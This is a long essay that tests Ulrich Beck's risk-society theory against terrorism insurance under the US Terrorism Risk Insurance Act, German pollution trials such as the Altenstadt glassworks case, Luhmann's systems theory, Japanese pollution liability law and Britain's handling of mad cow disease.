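An insurer with $5 billion of premiums in the relevant lines that lost $4 billion in one bombing would have borne about $715 million in 2003, made up of a $350 million deductible and a tenth of the rest. Today it would bear $1.6 billion, made up of a $1 billion deductible and a fifth of the rest, and the Treasury would pay the other $2.4 billion. The Treasury would then recover its money, plus 40 per cent, through a surcharge on commercial policyholders across the country, unless the attack was so large that the industry had already paid a set amount itself. As with accidents at American reactors, much of the money would come from a levy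 after the event.

The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance. The insurance director of the Consumer Federation of America, who had once run a federal reinsurance programme for riot damage, told senators in 2004 that private reinsurers had developed alongside his programme because it charged a sound price. He thought few would compete with a government that charged nothing. The Treasury reported in 2005 that the Act was crowding out private capacity, and the Congressional Budget Office said it also discouraged owners from protecting their buildings. Congress still renewed the Act in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. Bougen argues that lobbying by insurers and property owners decided the passage of the original Act and was one of several pressures behind the 2005 renewal, when one association of insurance agents boasted of 1,500 contacts with members of Congress in 24 hours. For the period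 after 2005, he gives more weight to the war on terror, which turned the scheme into a matter of national security, and to the Democrats winning control of Congress in 2006.

Buyers returned to the market more slowly than insurers. About a quarter of the broker Marsh's large American clients bought terrorism cover in 2003, and about 60 per cent did from the mid-2000s on. It typically cost them a few per cent of their property premium. Government auditors told the Senate in 2004 that lenders did not insist on cover where they thought the risk was low or non-existent. Some properties therefore lacked cover because nobody wanted it, a possibility that Beck's test does not allow for.

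The Act now expires on 31 December 2027. On 29 June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034 and, from 2029, to raise the loss above which the Treasury can certify an event as terrorism from $5 million to $10 million (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The Senate passed an extension by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Both versions run for seven years but differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026), so at the end of September the chambers still had to agree on one text.

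The bankers' association cites insurers' withdrawal from terrorism cover in 2001 as a reason to renew the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The property owners' association BOMA International (2026) says that borrowers faced technical defaults on their loans and delays in financing when the Act lapsed for about two weeks around New Year 2015. Both groups benefit from the scheme, and the lapse was too short to show whether private insurers would have provided the missing cover. The House sponsor says that nobody has ever made a claim under the Act. The Treasury did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism under it, so the scheme remains untested after almost twenty-four years.

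### Insuring without odds

The sociologists Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, found that insurance had compensated the losses reasonably well. Insurers, with the government as the manager of last resort, had then rebuilt the market so that many customers could still buy cover. Ericson and Doyle concluded that this contradicted much of what Beck had said about catastrophes and insurability. But they also found that insurers' own decisions about which risks they could not calculate had created a shortage of cover and left some customers without protection.

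Insurers manage without good statistics partly by limiting how much they can lose. They cap each policy and add up how much property they have insured near any likely target. They also exclude the worst cases, and many policies excluded chemical, biological and nuclear attacks even before the Act passed. An insurer that knows a two-tonne truck bomb will wreck the buildings within a certain distance can refuse to cover more than, say, $200 million within that distance, without knowing how likely an attack is.

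Insurers use catastrophe models to set premiums. A model begins with thousands of imagined events and computes the force of each at every insured address, then the damage to buildings of each type, and finally what the policies would pay. The anthropologist Stephen Collier, in *Enacting Catastrophe* (2008), traces this kind of reasoning to American civil defence planners in the Cold War, who had no record of nuclear attacks on cities to consult. They drew rings of blast damage on maps and counted the people and factories inside. Beck held that calculation breaks down without past statistics, but Collier argues that the lack of them led people to calculate differently, from the vulnerability of the people and property exposed.

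A terrorism model's estimates of damage deserve much more confidence than its estimates of how often attacks will happen. Engineers can test what explosives do to concrete, but the frequency estimates come largely from the opinions of security experts whom the modelling firms consult. Collier has shown that insurers can calculate risk without an archive of past losses, but the frequencies they use may still be guesses.

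Prices show how rough these guesses were. At the Senate hearing in 2004, the consumer federation's director used an industry model to present rates for a $10 million building with $5 million of contents. Terrorism cover for 2005 would cost $50,000 in New York, Washington, Chicago or San Francisco, $6,200 in five other large cities and $300 in the rest of the country. If the Act expired, the price in the first four cities would rise to $71,500. Bougen uses these figures to argue that insurers had made terrorism calculable, and notes that nobody disputed them, though this was because the hearing was running out of time.

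If the $71,500 premium only had to cover total destruction, each such building would be destroyed about once in 210 years, and nearly five in a thousand would be lost in an average year. Nothing like this has happened. A few enormous attacks could in theory produce that average, but most of the premium probably paid for capital and a margin for uncertainty, as in the example of the single reactor. Insurers can therefore quote an exact price for an event whose frequency they do not know. Beck underrated how easily they do this, but an exact price is not evidence that he was wrong about their lack of knowledge.

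Insurers can also pass the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. For example, an insurer might want $100 million of protection against a Florida hurricane. Investors put $100 million into a separate company, which keeps it in safe securities. Each year they receive the interest plus, say, $8 million from the insurer. If a hurricane of a specified strength strikes, the insurer takes the $100 million. Otherwise the investors get it back after three or four years. If the modelled chance of such a hurricane is 2 per cent a year, the investors' expected loss is $2 million a year, a quarter of what the insurer pays them. A pension fund may accept this because hurricanes have little to do with share prices and the bond is a tiny part of its holdings.

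Bougen discussed these bonds in an earlier article, *Catastrophe Risk* (2003), and argued that reinsurance had never depended on statistics as closely as Beck supposed. The bonds might also help to insure the lone reactor, whose insurer could not find $500 billion. The world's share and bond markets are worth more than $200 trillion, so the money exists if investors will risk it. They have risked very little on terrorism. In 2019 Pool Re, the British terrorism reinsurer, raised £75 million through such a bond, which would not pay for one large office tower. A big attack may also bring down share prices, so terrorism bonds do less to spread an investor's risks, and investors have less reason to trust models of terrorism than models of hurricanes.

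Hurricane cover had gone through a similar cycle after Andrew, which cost insurers about $15 billion in August 1992 and bankrupted several of them. They had based prices on claims from a few decades with few severe storms, while builders filled the Florida coast with houses. After the storm, many insurers tried to leave the state. Florida restricted their departure and set up a public reinsurance fund, new reinsurers opened in Bermuda, and insurers adopted the catastrophe models they had previously ignored. Insurers thus withdrew suddenly and the state stepped in even for a hazard with a century of records, so withdrawal alone cannot identify the kind of hazard Beck meant. In *The fate of the world may rest on humanity's most boring invention*, Pauly mentions descriptions of Florida as largely uninsurable, which seem too strong because most homeowners there still have private policies, though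 at very high prices.

### What is left of the insurance test

The philosophers Scott Campbell and Greg Currie, in *Against Beck* (2006), accuse Beck of not understanding the basics of the insurance industry. He had already softened his position in a 2002 article, accepting that private insurers would keep a role in covering terrorism and that firms, insurers and states would have to negotiate who paid for what. He returned to the question in his 2007 book, published in English as *World at Risk*, in a chapter called "The Insurance Principle: Criticism and Counter-Criticism". According to De Vries (2010), in *Onzekere wereld*, a Dutch review of the book, Beck concedes to Ericson and Doyle that private insurability does not mark the sharp boundary he had first looked for, but maintains that insurers are reaching their limits and increasingly rely on states to insure alongside them.

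The concession is large, because a boundary that is not sharp cannot be used to decide whether a given society has become a risk society. The rest of the reply is only partly right about terrorism. American insurers have come to rely on the state less, at least on paper, as the table of terms shows, yet no Congress has been willing to end a scheme meant to last three years. Britain has had a comparable scheme since 1993, after IRA bombs in the City of London drove reinsurers out, and it shows that a state can charge for its guarantee. Insurers pay premiums into Pool Re, which pays the Treasury for a guarantee it has never had to use. It is hard to say whether such guarantees persist because private cover would collapse without them or because they are convenient.

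Beck's argument is stronger on the exclusions. Government auditors reported in 2006 that private insurers were highly unlikely to expand cover for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks in the foreseeable future. A presidential working group agreed, but attributed this more to the nature and scale of such damage, "however caused", than to terrorism specifically. Private insurers are similarly reluctant to cover long-delayed radiation injuries from reactors. In both cases they avoid contamination, which spreads, persists and makes victims hard to count. Beck's 1986 account fits this pattern better than his later extension of it to terrorism in general.

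De Vries also gives an example that helps Beck more than the critics. Before 2008, banks bought protection against mortgage losses in the form of credit default swaps, contracts that work much like insurance. This large private market encouraged the banks to take enormous risks until governments had to rescue some of the largest institutions. Someone applying Beck's original test in 2006 would have found plenty of cover and concluded that the hazard was under control. Insurers and sellers of similar contracts can overestimate or underestimate a hazard, so the availability of cover is weak evidence of whether the hazard is under control.

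After the concession, Beck's *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* described the new dangers as "no longer insurable in their ultimate effects". This claim is defensible, since no company could pay for a nuclear attack on a large city. But it could also be made about a world war or a large asteroid impact, so it no longer distinguishes manufactured uncertainties from other disasters.

### Catastrophes on purpose

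The attacks also forced Beck to change his theory. Every danger he discussed in 1986 was an unwanted side effect of decisions made for other reasons. In his 2006 London lecture, he still treated ecological and financial dangers as side effects, but he called terrorism an intentional catastrophe. Terrorists use the vulnerability of modern societies as a weapon. The hijackers brought no explosives and instead flew fuelled airliners into two towers where tens of thousands of people worked.

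Accident probabilities are of little use for estimating the risk of terrorism. Suppose a plant has two safety systems, each of which fails once in a thousand demands. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once in a million demands, and engineers may reasonably call the plant safe. But a saboteur who understands the plant can disable both. The chance of a double failure then becomes the chance that somebody tries and succeeds, which the one-in-a-million figure does not measure. Unlike storms, attackers can also respond to defences, so better locks on cockpit doors make hijacking less likely but may make some other attack more likely.

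Beck's case against calculation is strongest where harm is intended, but it has a limit. Insurers have long priced burglary and arson, although both are deliberate and the people who commit them react to precautions such as locks. Insurers can do this because there are many burglars, whose separate decisions add up to a fairly steady rate. Intention prevents this kind of calculation only when the attackers are few and the attacks are rare and very large.

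In *The cosmopolitan state*, Beck distinguishes the attack itself from the threat that becomes universal because of it, and argues that fear of further attacks can do damage of its own. After September 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. These deaths were side effects of an intentional catastrophe, so one event can involve both of Beck's categories.

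The change also affects trust. Sali's *World Risk Society and the Response to Terrorism* summarises Beck's 2002 article and describes how intention replaces accident and active mistrust replaces active trust. Neighbours, operators and inspectors mostly have an interest in finding a leaking valve, but when the danger is a person, anyone might be concealing it. Beck later wrote that once a group counts as a risk, those who fear it no longer see any of its other features. He extended this worry in the 2006 lecture, remarking that technologies including artificial intelligence might put the means of war into individual hands.

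### Precaution

Ewald treats precaution as the next stage after accident insurance, for harms that money cannot repair. It applies when science can neither confirm nor rule out a serious and irreversible harm, whereas ordinary prevention, such as a seat belt, deals with known causes. The best-known official version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is cautiously worded and holds that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

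Beck contrasts two extremes, treating everything as safe until proven dangerous and treating nothing as safe until proven harmless. He was sympathetic to precaution, but the Iraq War made him wary of it. He argued that politicians lose more by failing to prevent a disaster than by overreacting to one that never comes, so they are always tempted to promise security they cannot deliver. He warned of a power game with "the hysteria of not-knowing", and thought that fear of terrorism was making it easier to contemplate torture and preventive nuclear strikes.

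According to the journalist Ron Suskind, the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, held in late 2001 that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly on reasoning of this kind, and its inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons it had feared.

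Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. Banning nuclear power avoids accidents but may mean burning more coal. Holding back a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. An invasion risks a long war, while leaving a hostile government alone risks letting it arm terrorists. He says people think the principle guides them because they notice only some of these risks. A vivid recent disaster makes one danger easy to imagine, and people then tend to focus on how bad the outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is.

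Beck could accept most of this, since he says himself that relying on there being no danger is "equally high risk", but he and Sunstein differ on the remedy. For most risks, Sunstein wants regulators to weigh costs and benefits on all sides. For potential catastrophes without reliable odds, he allows a narrower rule: compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the least bad. Taken by itself, this rule would have supported Cheney's case for invasion, however small the probability of an attack, because a nuclear explosion in New York is worse than almost anything that could have followed an invasion. Sunstein avoids this result by requiring realistic scenarios and attention to the losses the precaution itself would cause. But deciding which scenarios are realistic requires some estimate of their probability.

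Precaution is easier to defend where the law can place the burden of proof on a particular party. A rule that a chemical company must test a product before selling it does not forbid everything, because the company can satisfy the regulator by paying for studies, even if they cannot exclude every harm. This approach works less well for terrorism, where no manufacturer is applying for a licence and the burden falls on the suspect. In the months before the invasion, the United States demanded that Iraq prove it had no forbidden weapons, but no amount of inspection could have proved this to a government determined to doubt it.

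## The Altenstadt glassworks: pollution without a culprit

Requiring a company to prove its product safe helps only before the product goes on sale. Once people are ill, they or a public prosecutor usually have to prove the source of the harm, and Beck argued that with industrial pollution they mostly can't. His best-known example was a 1980s criminal trial against a lead-crystal factory in Altenstadt, a small community in eastern Bavaria.

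According to Beck's *From Industrial Society to the Risk Society* (1992), coin-sized flecks of lead and arsenic fell on the town. Fluoride vapours turned leaves brown, etched windows and made bricks crumble, and residents complained of rashes, nausea and headaches. Nobody doubted the source, since white dust poured from the factory's chimneys. On the tenth day of the trial, the presiding judge offered to drop the charges in return for DM 10,000, about €5,000.

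Beck used the story again in the essays translated as *Ecological Enlightenment*, and *World Risk Society* (1999) includes an essay with nearly the same title as the 1992 article. He doesn't name the firm, and later writers mostly repeat his account, so he is the main source for the details of the trial. The chemistry is plausible. Makers of lead crystal add lead and often arsenic to the glass, and they polish the finished pieces with hydrofluoric acid, which also attacks window panes. *Ehem. Bleikristallglashütte Frankonia in Warmensteinach* (Pedall and Neumann, 2014) lists lead, arsenic and fluoride among the pollutants in the buildings, soil and groundwater of another Bavarian lead-crystal works.

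Beck called the outcome typical. Of some 13,000 investigations into environmental offences in West Germany in 1985, he counted only 27 that ended in prison sentences, 24 of them suspended. His count leaves out fines, the usual penalty for such offences, so it understates how often offenders were punished. But in Altenstadt there seems to have been no conviction at all. German judges can end a trial for a lesser offence without a verdict, leaving the defendant's record clean, if the prosecutor and the defendant agree and the defendant pays a set sum.

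### How the blame disappears

Beck thought that strictly applying the "polluter pays" principle, which should have secured a conviction, had prevented one. A court that takes the principle literally has to connect a particular polluter with a particular injury.

Suppose that in a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 100 have severe headaches in an ordinary year and 160 do once the dust begins to fall. The dust has caused 60 of the cases, but nobody can tell which 60. The chance that it caused any one patient's headaches is 60 in 160, or 37.5 per cent. An American civil court, which asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, would have to turn away all 160 patients. If the dust caused 110 extra cases instead of 60, the chance would rise to 52 per cent and all 210 patients could win, including the 100 who would have had headaches anyway. A criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable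 doubt, could not convict in either case. Beck made a similar point in 1987, writing that the effects of the new hazards either appear only in disputes over statistical significance or look like isolated misfortunes.

Altenstadt's defendants also benefited because three other glassworks in the area emitted the same pollutants. Suppose each of the four emits 25 units of fluoride and people fall ill once the total passes 70. The total is 100, and it would still be 75 if any one of the works closed. Each owner can therefore truthfully say that closing his works would have spared nobody, although the four together have made the town ill. Beck sarcastically concluded that the more people pollute, the less pollution anyone commits.

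A German factory of this kind runs under a licence that limits its chimney emissions. Neighbours generally cannot use private law to close a licensed plant and can ask only for protective measures or, where these are impracticable, compensation. In *Politik in der Risikogesellschaft*, Beck (1991) used the phrase "legalized normal poisoning" to mean that limits are too lax or missing, while victims must supply a causal proof that nobody could supply. How officials set such limits is itself disputed.

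Finally, several offices divide the work of control. Typically one issues the licence, another measures emissions, a third looks after the workers inside the plant, and the prosecutor acts only if somebody files a complaint. The municipality needs the jobs. Each office can do its part correctly and still refer the residents to the next one.

Beck's account of the trial leaves out an offence of air pollution that has been in the German criminal code since 1980. It does not require proof that anyone fell ill, because emissions capable of damaging health, plants or valuable property outside the factory are enough. But in the version then in force, the operator also had to have grossly violated a duty under administrative law, such as a condition of the licence. If the prosecutor relied on this offence, the case depended more on the licence and less on the residents' rashes than Beck suggests.

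In 2009 Beck defined organized irresponsibility as the coexistence of *Zuständigkeit* and *Unzurechenbarkeit*. His translator gives these first as "responsibility" and "impunity", then in the next paragraph as "competence and impunity". *Zuständigkeit* is the everyday word for an office being in charge of a matter, so "competence" is the clearer translation. "Impunity" is slightly misleading because it suggests a known offender who escapes punishment, whereas *Unzurechenbarkeit* literally means that something cannot be attributed to anyone. Beck insisted that he did not mean a simple lack of responsibility. Duties can be assigned, but they are spread over business, science, politics and law, which produce the hazard jointly, and none of them has to answer for the whole.

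### The wood-preservative trial

Prosecutors in Frankfurt brought a case that involved only one manufacturer and one product, which should have made it easy if neighbouring chimneys and lax licences were the only obstacles at Altenstadt. In the 1970s many West Germans panelled their living rooms with wood and painted it with preservatives made by Desowag. These contained the insecticide lindane and pentachlorophenol (PCP), a fungicide contaminated with dioxins. The chemicals went on evaporating indoors for years. People complained of exhaustion, headaches, skin diseases and repeated infections, and in 1983 some of them founded a victims' association.

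The prosecutor Erich Schöndorf investigated for about five years before he charged two of the firm's managing directors in 1989. The Frankfurt regional court refused to try them until a higher court ordered it to. In May 1993, after a trial of about a year, the court gave each man a suspended sentence of one year for negligent bodily harm and negligent release of poisons.

The defence had argued that no one knew how such small doses could cause such varied complaints, and toxicologists testified on both sides. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the convictions in August 1995, chiefly because of a procedural error concerning an expert whom the defence had accused of bias. On causation, however, it sided with the prosecution. It held that a trial court need not know the biological mechanism, or list and rule out every other possible cause. The trial court may convict if the scientific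 findings and the other evidence, taken together, leave it in no doubt that the preservative at least contributed to the illness.

This ruling largely removed the obstacle Beck had described, but no one was convicted. A new trial would have meant hearing the experts again, more than ten years after the first complaints. In November 1996 the court ended the case in return for DM 100,000 from each defendant, and the firm gave about DM 4 million for a university chair in indoor air toxicology. Schöndorf left the prosecution service and wrote a bitter book about the affair.

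The outcome of the Frankfurt case supports Beck, but the reasons for it support him less. The case did not involve many polluters or overlapping authorities, and the highest court had accepted a workable standard of proof. The remaining obstacle was the cost of proving a contested effect to a criminal standard against defendants who could pay for their own expert evidence. This is an old difficulty, and explaining it does not require a theory of second modernity. West Germany's trial over thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects, ended without a verdict in 1970, after the manufacturer had agreed to pay the victims DM 100 million. Beck dated the risk society to roughly these years, so he could count that trial as an early case.

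### Luhmann's separate worlds

Beck developed his idea of organized irresponsibility in *Gegengifte* (1988) as an answer to Niklas Luhmann, whose book on ecological communication appeared in 1986, the same year as *Risk Society*. Luhmann held that modern society has no centre and consists of specialised systems made of communications, not people. Each system uses one basic distinction. The legal system distinguishes legal from illegal, and the economy distinguishes payment from non-payment. A system can therefore respond to a polluted town only if somebody translates the pollution into that system's terms.

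| System | The distinction it works with | What Altenstadt's dust becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Law | legal or illegal | Did the operator breach the licence? |
| Economy | payment or no payment | Does a filter cost more than the damages? |
| Science | true or false | Does fluoride at this dose cause rashes? |
| Politics | in office or in opposition | Will closing the works cost votes? |

The table shows why the residents were frustrated. Their question, "Who is going to stop this?", is missing from the third column, and Luhmann thought there was nobody they could ask. He thought the systems usually react too weakly to ecological dangers but sometimes too strongly, for instance when politicians promise measures that courts cannot enforce and firms cannot afford.

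In his 2009 summary, Beck attributes to Luhmann the principle that what nobody can control is not real. On this reading, protesters and dissenting experts become the true source of danger, because their noise disturbs the smooth running of the systems. Beck mocked this idea with the formula "Silence decontaminates!" The mockery is unfair, because Luhmann was making a claim about what society can react to. He wrote that fish or people may die, but that this has no effect on society as long as nobody communicates about it. That is close to Beck's own view that radioactivity exists for the public only through measurements and experts.

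Beck and Luhmann disagreed less about the diagnosis than about what follows from it. Luhmann regarded the division into systems as the achievement that makes modern society productive, and thought it could not be reversed. Beck argued that the same division allows institutions to claim authority over a hazard and refuse to answer for it. He accused Luhmann of treating institutions as fixed when they have a history and can change.

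Luhmann's reply can be put together from his later work on risk, which distinguishes the risk a decision-maker takes from the danger the decision creates for others. The factory owner risks fines and lost orders, while the neighbours are in danger. This division remains if an official accepts responsibility and closes the works, because her decision puts the glassworkers in danger of unemployment. A danger can also become a risk when people gain a way to avoid it. Luhmann's example was that getting wet was a danger before the umbrella was invented, but now anyone who leaves the umbrella at home is taking a risk. Likewise, a family that buys a house below the chimneys because it is cheap has turned some of its danger into risk, which a lawyer defending the factory will point out.

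The glassworkers are hard to fit into Beck's theory, since he tends to describe the affected as a single party with a shared interest in survival. But Luhmann's distinction also supports Beck, because the division between deciders and affected can be wider or narrower. Beck wanted people who are the "living side effects" of other people's decisions to have a legal right to a say in them. A licence hearing at which neighbours can call their own experts gives them some part in a decision that they would otherwise only suffer, though it does not make them owners of the factory. Lawyers soon took up the terms of the dispute, and in one chapter of *Strafrecht und Risiko*, Prittwitz (1993) asks whether Beck's risk society is really a danger society.

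### Repairing the law

Beck's claim that the law cannot cope is easy to overstate. In the 1991 introduction, he distinguished two stages of ecological conflict. In the first, environmentalists had to prove that there was any danger, and in West Germany they won. In the second, which he dated from the mid-1980s, nearly everyone professed concern for nature, and the fight was over who caused the damage and who should pay. He thought the environmental movement had stalled because it kept producing scientific horror scenarios when the obstacle had become the rules of evidence.

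Beck took hope from the history of workplace accidents, whose causes had also been ambiguous in the nineteenth century. If a machine tore off an arm, the worker might have made a mistake, the engineer might have designed the machine badly, or the employer might have set too fast a pace. Political struggle, agreements and legislation, such as the French law of 1898, settled the question where science had not. Beck proposed treating pollution similarly by shifting the burden of proof, admitting dissenting experts to official committees, making polluting industries compensate people such as hotel owners on a dirty coast, and negotiating compensation agreements between factories and their neighbours, which he said partly existed in Japan.

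Japanese judges had already done most of what Beck wanted. Between 1971 and 1973, victims won four famous lawsuits over mercury, cadmium and air pollution. In a mercury case at Niigata, the court held that once the victims had traced the poison to the company's gate, the company had to show that it was not the source. The Yokkaichi case, decided in 1972, is the closest to Altenstadt and dealt with three of the obstacles Beck describes. Residents with asthma sued six companies whose adjoining petrochemical and power plants emitted sulphur dioxide. The court accepted epidemiological evidence comparing illness in polluted and cleaner districts, instead of demanding separate proof for each patient. It held the companies jointly liable because they operated as a connected complex, and did not excuse them for having kept within official limits.

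A Japanese law of 1973 went further. Anyone with a listed respiratory disease who had lived or worked long enough in a designated polluted area could receive compensation without going to court. Factories across the country paid most of the cost through a charge on their sulphur emissions, and a tax on vehicles covered the rest. In the invented town above, such a scheme would compensate all 160 patients at the polluters' expense, although the dust had harmed only sixty. Like the old accident insurance, it gives up precision about individuals for certainty of payment. Critics in industry disliked paying for smokers' bronchitis, and the government stopped admitting new patients under the air-pollution part of the scheme in 1988, when sulphur levels had fallen steeply.

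Californian judges faced the problem of several possible culprits in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed tumours as a young woman. Around 200 companies had made DES, many to the same formula, and after so many years she could not find out which company had made her mother's tablets. The court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each had to pay its market share of the damages unless it could show that it had not made the tablets. A company with 30 per cent of sales would owe $300,000 of a $1 million award. It might pay too much or too little in any one case, but over many cases it would pay for about as much harm as it had caused.

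This solution depends on unusual facts. The tablets were interchangeable, and the cancer most closely associated with DES was so rare in young women that its cause was hardly in doubt. American courts have mostly refused to extend the rule to asbestos, whose products vary greatly in how dangerous they are. Altenstadt's four glassworks could have shared damages according to their emissions, but the judges would first have needed a way to decide which headaches the pollution had caused.

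The German Environmental Liability Act, passed in December 1990, only partly answers Beck. Operators of listed plants are liable without fault, and if a plant was capable of causing the damage, the law presumes that it did. Victims can demand information from the operator about what the plant used and released. But the presumption lapses if the operator shows that the plant ran normally and within its licence, or if something other than the listed plants could have caused the damage in the particular case. An Altenstadt resident with headaches would probably lose at either step. Someone with etched windows would do better, since a Bavarian town has few other sources of fluoride vapour. Beck complained that the genetic engineering law of the same year was equally half-hearted, because it announced strict liability but left the burden of proof with the injured. The liability act also requires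 the most hazardous plants to carry insurance or other financial cover, but the government never issued the regulation needed to put this into effect.

German judges had meanwhile eased the burden of proof in some pollution cases without waiting for legislation. In 1984 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a foundry whose dust had damaged a car's paintwork had to prove it had kept its emissions within acceptable bounds. Three years later, the same court rejected the claim of a forest owner whose trees were dying of air pollution. He could not sue the polluters, because thousands of distant power stations, factories and cars had contributed, so he sued the state for having permitted them. The judges said that compensation on this scale was a matter for parliament. Beck's claim holds best for damage of this kind, where the emitters are too many and too far away to bring into one courtroom.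 Legal remedies were possible for a town with four chimneys, but courts or legislators had to choose to adopt them.

Luhmann's followers can also claim these repairs as support, since each works by a legal device, such as a presumption or a shifted burden of proof, and the air becomes cleaner only if the resulting damages persuade firms to change. The legal theorist Gunther Teubner, who built on Luhmann, saw a deeper change. His *Die unsichtbare "Cupola"* (1995) describes a crisis of legal causality and a move towards collective attribution. It compares this move to Italian trials in which the lower courts sent many mafiosi to prison simply because they belonged to the Cupola, the secret leadership that was thought to decide on all major crimes. The comparison is uncomfortable because membership is a poor substitute for guilt. Imprisoning the manager of one glassworks for what three others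 emitted is harder to justify than holding all four firms jointly liable for damages.

German criminal lawyers have debated this point in relation to company boards. If five directors vote unanimously to keep selling a harmful product, each can argue that his own vote made no difference. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice rejected that argument in a case about a leather spray that had damaged customers' lungs. Some scholars want to go further and treat careless colleagues as joint offenders, without proof of what each one's carelessness caused. Puppe (2004), in *Wider die fahrlässige Mittäterschaft*, opposes this and denies that the unanimous-vote problem requires it.

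Beck's description of risk could also help defence lawyers. *How to Judge Safety Crime* (Marichalar, 2019) examines the Italian trials over the asbestos-cement company Eternit and identifies several ideas that make it hard to convict executives. One is that modern industrial risk is by nature impersonal and diluted, an idea close to Beck's own account. In the Eternit case, prosecutors in Turin charged the Swiss industrialist Stephan Schmidheiny with causing a continuing disaster, and relied on mortality figures for whole towns instead of proving each death separately. The trial court convicted him in 2012, and an appeal court raised his sentence to eighteen years. Italy's highest court quashed the conviction in 2014. It held that the disaster had ended when the factories closed in 1986, so the time limit for prosecution had run out, even though people were still dying.

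## Mad cow disease in Britain: who decides what counts as a risk

British officials took almost ten years to accept that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, endangered people, whereas nobody at Altenstadt had doubted that the dust came from the glassworks. More than 180,000 cattle fell ill, over four million were slaughtered, and 178 people in Britain died of the human form of the disease.

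Beck called the arrangements that settle what counts as a risk "relations of definition". In his Seoul lecture, he divides them into four groups of questions. Who determines that something is hazardous: the people who produce the hazard, those who benefit from it or those it may harm? What knowledge do they use, and who has the right to demand information from whom? What counts as proof when all knowledge is contested and probabilistic? And who decides on compensation, and do the people affected have a say in the rules?

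### The analogy with Marx

Beck modelled the idea on Marx's relations of production. In Marx's account, even a kind mill owner has power over his workers, who have to accept his terms because he owns the machines and they own only their ability to work. In a risk society, power comes from control of laboratories, case records, committee seats and the authority to declare something safe. People who fear a substance but cannot test it depend on those who can. In his London lecture, Beck says that powerful actors can therefore maximise risks for others and minimise them for themselves.

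Marx also thought that relations of production which had once helped industry grow would eventually hold it back. In Seoul, Beck similarly describes societies as prisoners of legal and scientific rules that do not account for what is specific about the new hazards.

The analogy is weaker on ownership. A mill has an owner whose profit can be worked out from the accounts, whereas the power to define a risk is divided among ministries, professors, companies and newspapers, who may harm themselves by misusing it. British farmers lost a great deal because their own ministry was wrong about beef.

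### The first cows

Government vets recognised the disease in November 1986. The cows stumbled, became nervous or aggressive, and died. Under the microscope, their brains were full of tiny holes. By the end of 1987 the ministry's epidemiologist, John Wilesmith, had identified the probable source as meat and bone meal, a protein supplement that renderers made from the remains of slaughtered animals, including cattle. Most scientists now think the infectious agent is a prion, a misfolded protein that survives temperatures that kill bacteria.

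The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food decided what counted as a hazard, and it was responsible for both the prosperity of farming and the safety of food. Its laboratory held the cattle brains and the records. In the first half of 1987 the laboratory restricted what its staff could tell outsiders, partly out of concern for exports, so vets in private practice learned of the disease later than they could have. According to a speech in the Commons (Hansard, 2001), ministers knew from 24 February 1988 that civil servants were worried about a possible link with human health, and did not tell the public.

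On 18 July 1988 the government banned the feeding of ruminant protein to ruminants, a group that includes cattle and sheep. From August it had sick cattle destroyed and paid farmers half the value of any that proved to have BSE. A farmer who reported a staggering cow therefore stood to lose money, and could avoid the loss by selling it for meat before anyone noticed. It is hard to know how many farmers did this. The government raised the payment to the full value in February 1990. Whoever set the compensation also influenced how much the ministry would find out, a connection that is easy to miss because Beck asks about the two separately.

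### "Remote"

In April 1988 ministers asked Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to lead a working party on the disease. Its members were distinguished scientists, but none specialised in spongiform brain diseases. In their report, published in February 1989, they wrote that the risk to humans "appears remote" and that cattle would probably be a dead-end host, but that the implications would be serious if this proved wrong. A junior minister, Baroness Trumpington, summarised the report in the House of Lords on the day it was published, and according to Hansard she described the risk as "very remote" by the end of her answer.

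The main evidence was scrapie, a related disease that had been present in British sheep for over 200 years without any sign that people caught it. The analogy was reasonable, but it assumed that BSE would behave like scrapie. The absence of human cases was no evidence either way, because kuru, a human disease of the same family, often takes more than ten years to appear. Even if thousands of people had been infected by beef eaten since the mid-1980s, Britain would have had no human cases in 1989, and it would still have been true that there was "no evidence of transmission".

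The working party recommended that makers of baby food avoid offal such as brain and spinal cord. The government agreed to make this a legal requirement, although its chief medical officer was satisfied that no manufacturer used such offal. It is hard to see why brain would be unsafe for a baby but safe for a three-year-old. Erik Millstone and Patrick van Zwanenberg, who studied the history of the government's advice on BSE, report that Southwood later said the working party had regarded a wider ban as a non-starter with the ministry. If so, the scientists had limited their advice to what they thought officials would accept, and the officials then quoted it as independent science.

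In November 1989 ministers nevertheless banned these offals from all human food in England and Wales, going further than their experts had recommended. This was probably the most useful measure of the period. It doesn't fit the view that those in power minimise every danger to consumers.

### The hamburger

In May 1990 vets reported that a Siamese cat in Bristol had died of a spongiform brain disease. Cats were not known to catch scrapie, a similar disease in sheep, so comparing mad cow disease to scrapie had become much less reassuring. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* describes how the agriculture minister, John Gummer, handed a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras, which he did days after the vets' report.

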